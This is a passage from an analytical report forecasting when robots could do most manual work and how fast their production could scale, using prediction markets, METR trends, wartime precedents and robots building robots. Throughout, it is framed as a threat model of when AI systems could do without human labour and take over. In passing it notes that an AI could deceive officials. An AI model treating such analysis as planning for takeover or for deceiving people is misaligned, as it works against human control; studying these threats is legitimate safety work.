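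A larger group, of thousands of engineers at a robotics conference in China, heard a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no beforehand, and even more did afterwards (Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*). But a robot could be capable of most jobs in 2040 and still not replace most workers by 2050, because of its cost, the law or a shortage of factories. The capable robot might also not be a humanoid. The vote didn't record probabilities either, so an engineer who thought the chance was 40% would have voted the same way as one who thought it was zero.

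Prediction markets give probabilities. The table shows Manifold's prices at different times for a robot passing the Coffee test under the site's rather lenient rules.

| Deadline | Price | Date of price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 92% | January 2025 | 8 |
| Before 2030 | 80% | April 2025 | 14 |
| Before 2029 | 56% | November 2025 | 18 |
| Before 2029 | 73% | May 2026 | 22 |

Two prices are enough to calculate a yearly chance. At 56%, Manifold traders gave a 44% chance that no robot would have passed by the start of 2029. At 92%, Manifold traders left only an 8% chance of no pass by the start of 2035. If h is the chance of a first pass in each of the six years between, provided that no robot has passed already, then:

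0.44 × (1 − h)⁶ = 0.08, so h ≈ 25%

This estimate depends heavily on which prices are used. If the later Manifold price of 73% replaces the 56%, h falls to 18%. Manifold traders also gave an 80% chance of a pass before 2030. Together with the 56% for 2029, this implies that if no robot has passed by the start of 2029, there is a 55% chance that one will pass during that year. A trader noticed the jump and asked for an explanation in the comments. The most likely explanation is that the prices come from different months and different small groups of people. In July 2025, the 23 traders in Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* gave about a 71% chance of a pass by the end of 2030, which is lower than the 80% from a smaller group even though the deadline is a year later.

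With so few traders, one enthusiast can move a price a lot. Traders bet play money, so they lose little when they are wrong, and a correct bet on 2035 ties up their stake for years. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers the whole site and is weak evidence about one market with eight traders. It is hard to interpret Manifold prices that give a robot's pass before 2029 almost the same chance as a documented human pass before 2040.

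The rise from 56% to 73% may still contain some information. If traders had learned nothing new, the probability would have fallen from 56% in November to about 50% by May, because less time was left before the deadline. They had apparently become more optimistic, perhaps because of new demonstrations, but the four extra traders could also account for the change.

### Trends in time horizons

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares growth across several kinds of work in the 50% horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. On software tasks, leading models had a horizon of about 100 minutes, which had doubled roughly every four months since 2024. On tasks that required using a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put this kind of work about two years behind software.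 The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

The forecast depends heavily on whether robot work is more like using a computer or driving. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. If robot work is like using a computer, robots will stay a few years behind software, but if it is like driving, they will fall further and further behind.

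Driving seems closer to a robot's work, because a car also has to act in real time among people and objects it can't control. But the 20-month figure is based only on Tesla. METR took the average distance that Teslas travelled before the driver had to take over and converted it to a 50% horizon. The data came largely from drivers who chose to report it, and they may have used the software mainly on roads where they expected it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

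METR also applied its method to robot arms, using 18 tasks from a benchmark called RLBench. It used the length of each recorded demonstration as the human time and took the robots' scores from a public leaderboard. METR still wants success rates for the individual tasks, to test whether longer tasks are harder for robots. Without them, a doubling time for robot arms would be too uncertain to base a date on.

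Robot tasks may be hard for reasons other than their length. The general models that Artificial Analysis tested on a simulated humanoid walked reliably but almost never loaded a dish, though a person might take about as long to do either. Similarly, METR left video understanding out of its main analysis because models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. Separate trends for walking, carrying, inserting and repairing would probably give better forecasts than a single horizon for all robot tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

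Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that a horizon also depends on how often the robot has to succeed. If a failure is equally likely at every minute, the length of task that a robot completes 95% of the time is about a thirteenth of the length it completes half the time, and at 99% it is about one sixty-ninth. Going from 50% to 95% on the same task therefore takes nearly four doublings of the horizon. That is 15 months at software's pace and more than six years at Tesla's.

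The most useful trend would come from sending each new generation of robots into a fresh random sample of homes to do the same chores. Companies seem to have published only single trials of this kind, such as Figure's in 30 homes. GPT-6 Astra improved very quickly between versions on the simulated humanoid, but two scores from one simulator aren't enough to establish a doubling time for real kitchens.

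### Touch, data and transfer

Extrapolating from trends only works if the methods that have worked so far keep working, and Brooks thinks they won't. In a September 2025 essay, he predicted that over the next 15 years people would waste a lot of money on today's humanoids and then mostly forget them. In a profile in the Deccan Herald, he explains that people have good ways to record and share language and pictures, but nothing comparable for touch. Human fingers collect many kinds of information that a camera doesn't capture. He argues that no amount of video will teach a robot to use its hands as a person does.

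Developers can add touch sensors to robots, or record the forces inside a robot's joints while a person steers it. Sunday's gloves already record how hard people grip. It is unclear whether these methods will be cheap enough at the scale training needs. Physical Intelligence's robots also did more without force sensors than Holson had expected. Brooks's argument therefore better supports the prediction that human-level dexterity is far off than the prediction that robots will be useless. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, similarly says that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity.

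Velagapudi's reply only partly solves the problem of how an AI system could do without people. Robots with clumsy hands could take over a lot of work and still leave the awkward repairs undone. Machines designed for clumsy hands would reduce the number of those repairs, but somebody would have to install the machines first.

Brooks also thinks humanoids are dangerous, and says he would not stand within a metre of one, because a heavy machine that loses its balance can hurt people. Rethink Robotics, which he co-founded, built robots that were safe enough to work beside people, but industry observers say the safety mechanisms made them less precise. The need for safety could easily delay household robots by years. It would matter much less in a power station with few people in it, and a wheeled base largely avoids the problem of falling. As far as safety is concerned, robots may therefore be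 ready for the industrial work that AI systems depend on earlier than predictions about homes suggest.

The shortage of training data is a separate obstacle. Figure is trying to overcome it by filming people in homes owned by the property company Brookfield, which has over 100,000 of them. Figure's robots learned to navigate from this video alone, with no recordings of robots. For navigation, the network only had to output a speed and a direction. Videos of people contain most of the information a robot needs for that, but much less of what it needs to loosen a seized bolt.

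Simulation has had a similar pattern of success. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026) that most modern humanoids walk with controllers that learned in simulation. Robots at the RoboCup football competition now fall less often, and teams can use them without a person following each one. He credits a combination of better hardware, algorithms and training. He also says that humanoids that could simply take over from a person absolutely do not exist yet. One reason he gives is that a humanoid has to manage forces and speeds as well as positions, which makes planning much harder. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that robots are very good at acrobatics but nowhere near people in dexterity.

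Researchers disagree about whether more data would be enough. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that methods that succeeded with language do not work for robots. Physical Intelligence reports early signs that those methods might work. A robot running its π0.7 model came close to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on (*MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality*). Coming close is a low standard, but a system that could only repeat its training would not be expected to get that far.

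General AI models provide a different kind of evidence, because they have learned mostly from text and pictures. In RoboCurve's safety trials, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, while MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, completed 6 of 71 (Tom's Hardware). Knowledge from outside robotics evidently transfers to robot tasks to some extent. But MolmoAct2 is a weak baseline, since it failed all 100 attempts on another RoboCurve benchmark. The best specialised models still beat Astra at precise work.

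If transfer keeps improving, robots and general AI could mature at about the same time. Like a robot, software that deals with customers or books a taxi has to act on incomplete information and recover from unexpected events. A developer who solves these problems for software may have solved much of the problem of controlling a robot. This argument is plausible for planning, perception and recovery, which are a large part of the Coffee test, but it hardly applies to hardware problems such as finger motors that overheat. It also depends on robot bodies already being nearly good enough, as Tedrake thinks they are when a person controls them.

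### Whether AI could speed up the research

AI systems that can do research could bring the capability date forward by writing training software, designing simulations, analysing failed attempts and suggesting better designs for robot hands. RoboCurve's better control tools doubled Astra's success rate with the bottles without changing the model, so some gains are available from software alone.

Brooks once warned that most of the work of making a product remains after the research is done. Aaron Edsinger, then a graduate student building humanoids, had asked him for advice on starting a company. According to the Deccan Herald, Brooks told him to picture a finished product as a sheet of graph paper on which his dissertation had coloured in one square. The other squares were reliability, manufacturing and deployment.

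A simple formula shows how much this matters:

time needed = physical work + research / speed-up

Suppose a useful repair robot is eight years away, with four years of research that AI could speed up and four years of physical work that it could not. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the robot takes 4.4 years. If the research becomes instantaneous, the robot still takes four. If only one of the eight years were physical work, a tenfold speed-up would cut the total to 1.7 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that the date depends more on how much of the remaining work is physical than on exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

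Some physical testing goes faster with more robots. Evidence for a 99.99% success rate requires about 30,000 successes in a row. At three attempts an hour, that takes 10,000 hours of robot time, or just over four days with a hundred robots. But testing whether a design lasts 10,000 hours means running a robot for that long, however many robots are available. That takes nearly 14 months without a break. Engineers can shorten such tests by using heavier loads or higher temperatures, but the shorter tests may miss faults that develop only in ordinary use. A major redesign would mean repeating much of the testing.

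Research by AI systems would help most if today's robot bodies are good enough and lack only a good controller. AI systems could then bring the capability date forward by years soon after they became good researchers. If hands and motors are the main problem, the gain would be smaller, though better simulation could still reduce the number of designs that engineers have to build and wear out.

### A procedure for a dated range

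A forecaster can combine these kinds of evidence in the following way.

1. State the work, the places, the whole-task success rate, the time limit and the amount of human help allowed. For commercial work, the top grade used by Rivière and Denain is a reasonable alternative, since it requires proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.
2. Estimate how often the best present robot would succeed at that work under those conditions.
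3. Convert both success rates into failures per attempt, and count how many times the number of failures has to halve.
4. Choose a fast, a middle and a slow halving time, and give each a probability. Keep some probability for the chance that progress stalls.
5. Add time for building and testing the robot.
6. Adjust the result towards the record of past predictions.
7. Say in advance which new results would change the forecast.

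The first step, fixing a definition, prevents most of the confusion. Brooks complains in the Los Angeles Times that "self-driving" once meant a car that needed no driver, on board or remote, and that promoters later loosened the definition. They could easily do the same with "general-purpose robot".

### A worked example

Here, the capability means a robot that can make coffee in 95% of randomly chosen homes, within 20 minutes and with no human help beyond the householder's answers. We assume that the best robot in December 2026 would succeed in 10% of homes. Nobody has measured this rate, so the 10% is a guess based on robots that can do many of the steps but have never had to do them all in one unfamiliar kitchen.

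If failures occur at a constant rate, then:

failures per attempt = −ln(success rate)

A 10% success rate means an average of 2.3 unrecoverable failures per attempt, and a 95% success rate means 0.051. To get from 10% to 95%, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 45, or about 5.5 halvings. Halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, so METR's doubling times can be used for the fast and slow cases. The 12-month doubling time in the middle case is an assumption.

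| Success rate now | Halving every 4 months | Every 12 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | February 2029 | June 2033 | October 2037 |
| 10% | October 2028 | June 2032 | February 2036 |
| 30% | June 2028 | July 2031 | July 2034 |

The starting point affects the arrival date less than the halving time does. A robot that starts at 1% instead of 30% reaches the capability less than a year later in the fast case and a little over three years later in the slow case. For a robot that starts at 10%, the date is seven years later in the slow case than in the fast one.

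Allowing another year for combining the skills in one machine and for independent tests, a start at 10% gives dates of late 2029 in the fast case, mid-2033 in the middle case and early 2037 in the slow case. Suppose these cases have probabilities of 15%, 40% and 25%, with the remaining 20% for a stall caused by problems with touch, hardware or something nobody has thought of. The fast case gets only 15% because the one physical trend METR measured was the slow one. The last column below gives these scenarios three quarters of the weight and Laplace's rule, counted from 1983, one quarter.

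| By the end of | Scenarios | Past record alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15% | 6% | 13% |
| 2033 | 55% | 14% | 45% |
| 2037 | 80% | 20% | 65% |

The combined forecast has a median of about the end of 2034, with more than a third of the probability after 2037. It may put the date too late, since the past record is about robots that can do much more than make coffee. Raising the fast case to 40%, and taking the difference from the slow case and the stall, would make the median much earlier, so the probabilities given to each case deserve more debate than the calculation that combines them.

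This forecast is compatible with the 73% chance that Manifold traders gave to a pass before 2029, because their market may count a single documented success. A robot that works in 10% of homes has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried in ten. The first video of a pass could therefore come years before a dependable robot, perhaps as soon as a company decides to try.

Repeating Figure's trial would be a good test of the assumptions. Its robots succeeded in 56% of attempts in September 2026. A year later, they should succeed in about 93% if their failure rate halves every four months, 75% if it halves every 12 months, and 68% if it halves every 20. A trial of the same size could identify the fast case quite clearly. It would be hard to tell the middle case from the slow one, because differences between homes alone could shift the result by seven percentage points.

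Robots would have to be more reliable to do the work that keeps AI systems running. Suppose a repair takes a skilled person two hours, about 17 times as long as making coffee, and the robot fails as often per minute as it does when making coffee. Reaching 95% success then takes about four more halvings of the failure rate. With the same extra year, the dates are early 2031 in the fast case, mid-2037 in the middle one and the end of 2043 in the slow one. Repairs are probably also harder per minute than making coffee, since each fault can be different and there is no householder to ask.

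## How to forecast the number of robots

Once a robot can do the work, AI systems would still need enough robots to do it. The earlier illustrative estimate was that replacing 10 million human workers would take 8 million robots. Factories have so far made less than 1% of that number of humanoids.

### What the counts include

The market research firm Counterpoint recorded 16,000 new humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports over 16,000 in the third quarter alone. At the third-quarter rate, makers would ship about 64,000 a year.

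Other firms get different numbers for the same half-year. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids (Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026), while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

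The lowest figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, which puts 2025 sales at about 7,000. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the IFR counts only robots taller than 140 cm that are bought for commercial and professional work. The height limit alone excludes Unitree's G1, which has shipped more units than any other model. The IFR also excludes consumer and military humanoids but doesn't require legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

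Counterpoint doesn't require legs either, and Unitree has complained for months that this favors AGIBOT, which sells many robots on wheels. Counterpoint's choice is better for the question of takeover, because a general-purpose robot doesn't need legs. How buyers use the robots matters more. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026: 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and producing data, 19% into guiding visitors, 12.8% into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics. If those shares still hold, only about 11,300 of the 64,000 robots a year go to factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses make up over 70%, but it may count robots that greet theme park visitors as commercial.

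| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | About 7,000 | Over 140 cm tall, for commercial and professional work |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 | Legged and wheeled, all uses |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | Not stated |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Legged and wheeled, all uses |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | Not stated |
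| Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Counterpoint | January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 | Legged and wheeled, all uses |

Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock at 5 million at the end of 2025, after factories installed over 600,000 that year. IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, only about 7% annual growth from its 2026 forecast. Few of these robots are general-purpose, but they show that the industry can already make precise arms in large numbers.

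Shipments deserve more weight than makers' statements about capacity. Agility Robotics designed its RoboFab factory in the United States to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but it currently makes perhaps 150 to 500, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 guidance for its industrial Walker S series to 5,000 robots. That number is more useful because the company will soon have to report whether it delivered them.

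### From yearly output to a stock

Suppose output doubles at regular intervals. If makers ship A robots in the first interval, they ship 2A in the next and 4A in the one after that. After n intervals, the total is:

stock = A × (2ⁿ − 1)

If makers ship 50,000 robots in the first year and output doubles yearly, the total after n years is 50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which reaches 8 million after about 7.3 years. The table gives the time for other starting rates and growth rates.

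| Robots a year at the start | Output doubles every two years | Every year | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,300 (factories and logistics only) | 16.9 years | 9.5 years | 5.2 years |
| 50,000 (round figure) | 12.7 years | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 64,000 (current rate) | 12.0 years | 7.0 years | 4.0 years |

Starting from the current production rate in December 2026, the stock of robots would reach 8 million in late 2033 if production doubles every year, or in late 2030 if it doubles every six months. Both dates are based on the assumption that today's robot bodies are good enough and need only a better controller.

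Errors in the target matter less than errors in the growth rate. Tripling the target to 24 million robots adds only 1.6 doublings, and even 61 million, the highest of the earlier estimates, adds fewer than three.

The formula assumes that no robot wears out. With steady growth, the share of all the robots ever made that still work is:

share still working = 1 − 2^(−lifetime / doubling time)

If robots last three years and output doubles yearly, seven eighths of all robots built so far are still working, because most were made recently. If they last only a year, half have failed, so it takes one more doubling to reach the same stock. Short lifetimes matter much more once growth stops. Keeping a stock of 8 million robots that last three years requires 2.7 million replacements a year, about 40 times the number of robots makers ship now.

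### Which growth rate to use

Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. They warn against extending this trend because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which firms buy for inspection and security, are better evidence of how fast production of useful robots can grow. Their production reached about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, was doubling every eight years.

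So far, growth in humanoid robot shipments has hardly slowed. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 shipments in 2026, up from 16,000 in 2025, a doubling about every seven months. Forecasts for the rest of the decade show slower growth. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to rise from around 60,000 in 2026 to half a million by 2030, doubling every 16 months. Bank of America expects growth from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026), which is close to doubling every year.

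Bank of America's starting figure already looks too high. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months, so to reach it makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the quarter before. The bank's forecast for 2030 could still be right, but growth would have to be faster than it assumed. eWeek's *China’s ‘Decade of the Robot’ Could Bring 24M Humanoids by 2035* reports that Barclays expects up to 24 million humanoids in China by 2035 in its optimistic scenario, which is roughly what yearly doubling would give.

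All these forecasters assume that robots improve gradually and that firms buy them when doing so is profitable. A robot that could do most manual work would cause a much larger jump in demand, so the relevant precedents are industries that suddenly had to produce far more.

### Wars and electric cars

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts with the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so if half of this capacity carried over, the same factories could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Without car factories, he says, production would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, or for 14 years if it started from the current rate.

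One of Todd's readers points out that weight is a crude way to compare a robot with a car, because much more of a robot consists of precise moving parts. The reader adds that shortages of parts and materials hold up car factories more often than a lack of floor space. Each finished robot also needs careful calibration. The reader expects the step from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, partly because people still build such machines by hand. The point about shortages still applies, but this last part of the argument is out of date. AGIBOT alone had made 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

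Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
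| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

To go from 64,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output would have to grow about sevenfold every year. None of these industries managed that, even under government orders. Todd's five-year figure is therefore more useful as an estimate of the car industry's metal and factory space than as a forecast.

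Electric cars are a closer match in one respect, since private buyers paid for them and makers had to develop new supply chains as they grew. Fortune reports that Bank of America forecasts humanoid growth of 86% a year, which the magazine describes as steeper than the early market for electric cars. A forecaster relying on that precedent would therefore expect humanoid output to take more than a year to double. Todd notes that in many years Tesla more than doubled its car production, but one company can outgrow its industry by taking customers from others. However, an electric car replaces something the buyer could already get, while a capable robot would do work that firms now pay wages for.

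Denain and Rivière combine the precedents with an engineering estimate. They imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when makers produce about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then grew as fast as it did in the wartime industries, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their engineering estimate, based on how long factories take to build and how many joints suppliers can make, is lower. It suggests that 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

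If annual output rose smoothly from 200,000 robots to the plausible range of 5 to 10 million, makers would produce 4.5 to 7.5 million robots over the three years, close to the target stock of 8 million. The total would probably be lower, because Denain and Rivière expect makers to spend much of 2028 building factories, which would delay most production until late in the period.

The scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, is much faster. According to Knowt's study notes on it, also titled *AI 2027*, production reaches a million units a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment. Makers shipped about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026. If the million were all humanoids, output would have to double about every three months until mid-2028. Including the specialised equipment lowers the required growth somewhat, but it would still be well above anything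 in the wartime record. Kokotajlo accepts the comparison with war, since he imagines converting car factories to make robots as governments once converted them to make weapons. He expects superintelligent AI systems to organise the conversion faster than people could.

### When robots build robots

In the estimates so far, human labor limits production. But robots that can do most manual work can also make more robots, so each new robot adds to the workforce that builds them.

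Suppose there are N robots, each works h hours a year, and a new robot takes L robot-hours to make, including its parts and materials. If the robots do nothing else, they produce hN / L new robots a year. Growth in proportion to the existing stock is exponential, and the time it takes to double is:

doubling time = ln 2 × L / h

With h = 5,000 hours a year, the stock doubles in 0.7 years if L is 5,000 hours and in 2.8 years if L is 20,000. This assumes that labour is the only limit, so the robots never have to wait for ore, electricity or machine tools. It also assumes they last for ever. If a fraction 1/D of the stock wears out each year, where D is the average lifetime in years, the formula becomes:

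doubling time = ln 2 / (h / L − 1 / D)

| Robot-hours to make one robot | No wear | Average lifetime of 5 years | Average lifetime of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 10,000 | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 20,000 | 2.8 years | 13.9 years | The stock shrinks |

In the last case, a robot works 15,000 hours in its life but takes 20,000 hours to replace. Todd assumes a robot works day and night for three years, which is over 26,000 hours and much longer than any humanoid has publicly demonstrated.

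Nobody knows L, but it can be roughly estimated. Assembly is a small part of L. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or 8 to 24 hours of work per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. Nearly all the rest of the labour goes into making the parts and materials and building the factories.

The cost of a robot's parts gives a rough estimate of the total work needed to build it. Bank of America puts that cost at $35,000 for a humanoid made in China in 2025. If all of that money eventually went to wages, at an assumed $10 an hour, building the robot would take 3,500 hours of human work. Robots half as productive as people would need 7,000 hours, so the number of robots would double in about a year if none wore out. The estimate of hours is too high to the extent that the $35,000 includes profits and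 payments for land, and too low if miners and component workers earn less than $10 an hour. Bank of America expects the cost to fall below $17,000 by 2030, which would roughly halve the estimate.

If L is 5,000, each robot can make one new robot a year. The roughly 54,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted from the start of 2025 to September 2026 could then build about 54,000 a year, if they could do every job in the supply chain and did no other work. That is nearly as many as human workers build now. So robots with those abilities could speed up their own production before they became very numerous.

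Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes growth in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and with present physical technology the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Finally, extremely small machines take over the work. The first stage is particularly relevant to takeover because it does not require capable robots. If a tenfold increase took three years, output would double about every 11 months while people still did the manual work.

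*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gets a similar figure from government statistics. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, and companion tables record the machines and buildings it uses. Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. In the calculation, output doubles about once a year. It still doubles in well under two years if construction takes time, and every 20 months if half of the output goes to consumers.

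Binder also finds that making the robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce. This suggests that the labour formula leaves out the more important limit, which is how fast the economy can build the power stations, steelworks and machine tools that robots need. Those take about a year to double, so they would slow the growth in robots even if robots could copy themselves in six months.

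Forethought and Binder agree on a doubling time of about a year, and Knowt's notes give a similar figure for the early robot economy in *AI 2027*. All three estimates depend on the assumption that machines can do all the physical work. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, and that hardware isn't the obstacle. The hardware problems already described, such as overheating finger motors and weak touch sensing, make that assumption less reliable than his arithmetic.

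He considers that some tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks had been automated could move to the tasks that hadn't. This answer works well for an economy that includes people, but not for AI systems trying to do without them.

The starting point also matters. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That is at or above the top of Denain and Rivière's range, mainly because they deliberately left out robots that build robots and assumed that human managers and workers ran everything.

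### What could hold production back

**Joints.** A motor spins fast but with little force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every one went into a humanoid. They put the limit at 1.25 million humanoids a year for torque sensors, 1.5 million for one type of screw and about 4.5 million for servo motors.

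If the current rate doubled every year, it would reach 500,000 robots in the fourth year. That leaves suppliers some time, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030. With very strong demand, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers need tight tolerances but not the clean rooms of a chip factory. Parts would be harder to get for unusual designs than for standard ones. Elon Musk says that almost every part of Tesla's Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

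**Hands.** The 500,000 figure assumes fairly simple hands. Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and if other makers followed Tesla, demand for reducers could triple or more. Finger gears are also much smaller than knee gears, so factories that make knee joints can't easily switch to making them. AgiLink, a company that AGIBOT spun off to make dexterous hands, has produced over 15,000 hands, enough for 7,500 two-handed robots (City News Service, *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, 2026). Simple grippers would avoid the shortage, and Physical Intelligence has done precise work with them, but repair crews would probably need better hands than warehouses do.

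**Magnets, batteries and power.** Robot motors usually contain strong magnets made with rare earth metals, most of which come from Chinese refineries. Chinese export restrictions could hold back robot makers in other countries even if the world had enough magnets. Batteries are not a serious limit. The world makes about 2 billion kWh of them a year, and 8 million robots with an assumed 3 kWh each would need about 1% of one year's production. The robots would not use much electricity either. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kW each, all 8 million running at once would draw 2.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

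**Factories and permits.** Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take roughly 40,000 workers. A new plant could open in six to nine months in China regardless of cost, but usually takes at least two years in Western countries, probably partly because of permits. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months in the United States. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, points out that China also has an advantage in suppliers, since its car and electronics industries make many of the parts that robots need.

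Governments could use permits to slow the buildup of robots. Binder doubts that this would stop it for long, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than the others. His argument is strongest for ordinary economic competition. A government that thought the robots might help AI systems take power from it would have a reason to refuse them however rich its neighbours became.

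**Demand.** Weak demand currently limits the number of robots more than the supply of parts does. The IFR lists several obstacles, including safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says robots in factories and warehouses are still mostly proofs of concept, and he expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Even a working product can spread slowly, as in Lee's example of delivery robots. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says Waymo will still need years before most taxis are driverless.

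Ordinary industrial robots show that robots can be durable. The IFR's count of robots in service grew by 9% in 2025 while factories installed about 600,000, which implies that only around 180,000 left service, roughly 4% of the total. But unlike a fixed arm, a humanoid can fall over and carries its own battery, and it has many more small joints that can fail.

### What capable AI could speed up

Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make production grow two to ten times faster than it has in the past. If production doubled every year, it would take 14 years to go from the current rate to a billion robots a year, so his guess shortens that to between 1.4 and 7 years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* expects it to take about one year from the arrival of superintelligence. Todd agrees that huge profits would encourage firms to build quickly, but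 he suspects governments had stronger incentives and better coordination in the Second World War.

AI could relieve some limits much more than others. It would help most with demand, because better controllers would make the robots useful and give firms a reason to pay for factories and parts. It could also design robots with fewer reducers, do more with simple grippers, and find faults in a new production line. It could direct inexperienced workers, which could ease the shortage of people skilled at building and running factories.

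AI systems would do less to speed up the supply of equipment that takes time to make. A reducer factory needs grinding machines, which come from other factories with their own orders to fill. Better planning can get these machines to the right places, but it can't produce thousands of them at once. Durability tests would still take months. Permits depend on officials, whom an AI system could persuade or deceive but not simply speed up.

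Orders for the machines that make reducers, motors and hands would therefore probably be the most useful early sign of a rapid buildup. Suppliers have to buy these machines before they can expand, so the orders should rise well before robot shipments do. Without such orders, the supply of parts would soon limit any large rise in shipments.

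## How to compare the robot and takeover timelines

The comparison involves three dates. A is the date when some AI system could first attempt a takeover with a real chance of success, C is the capability date for the work it needs done, and S is the date when there are enough robots to do that work. A could come before, between or after the other two.

If an AI needs robots before it can take power, then:

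earliest takeover = A or S, whichever is later

If an AI can take power with human help and existing machines, the earliest takeover date is A, whatever happens in robotics. These are only the earliest possible dates, because an AI that could take power might never try.

### Stand-ins for the first date

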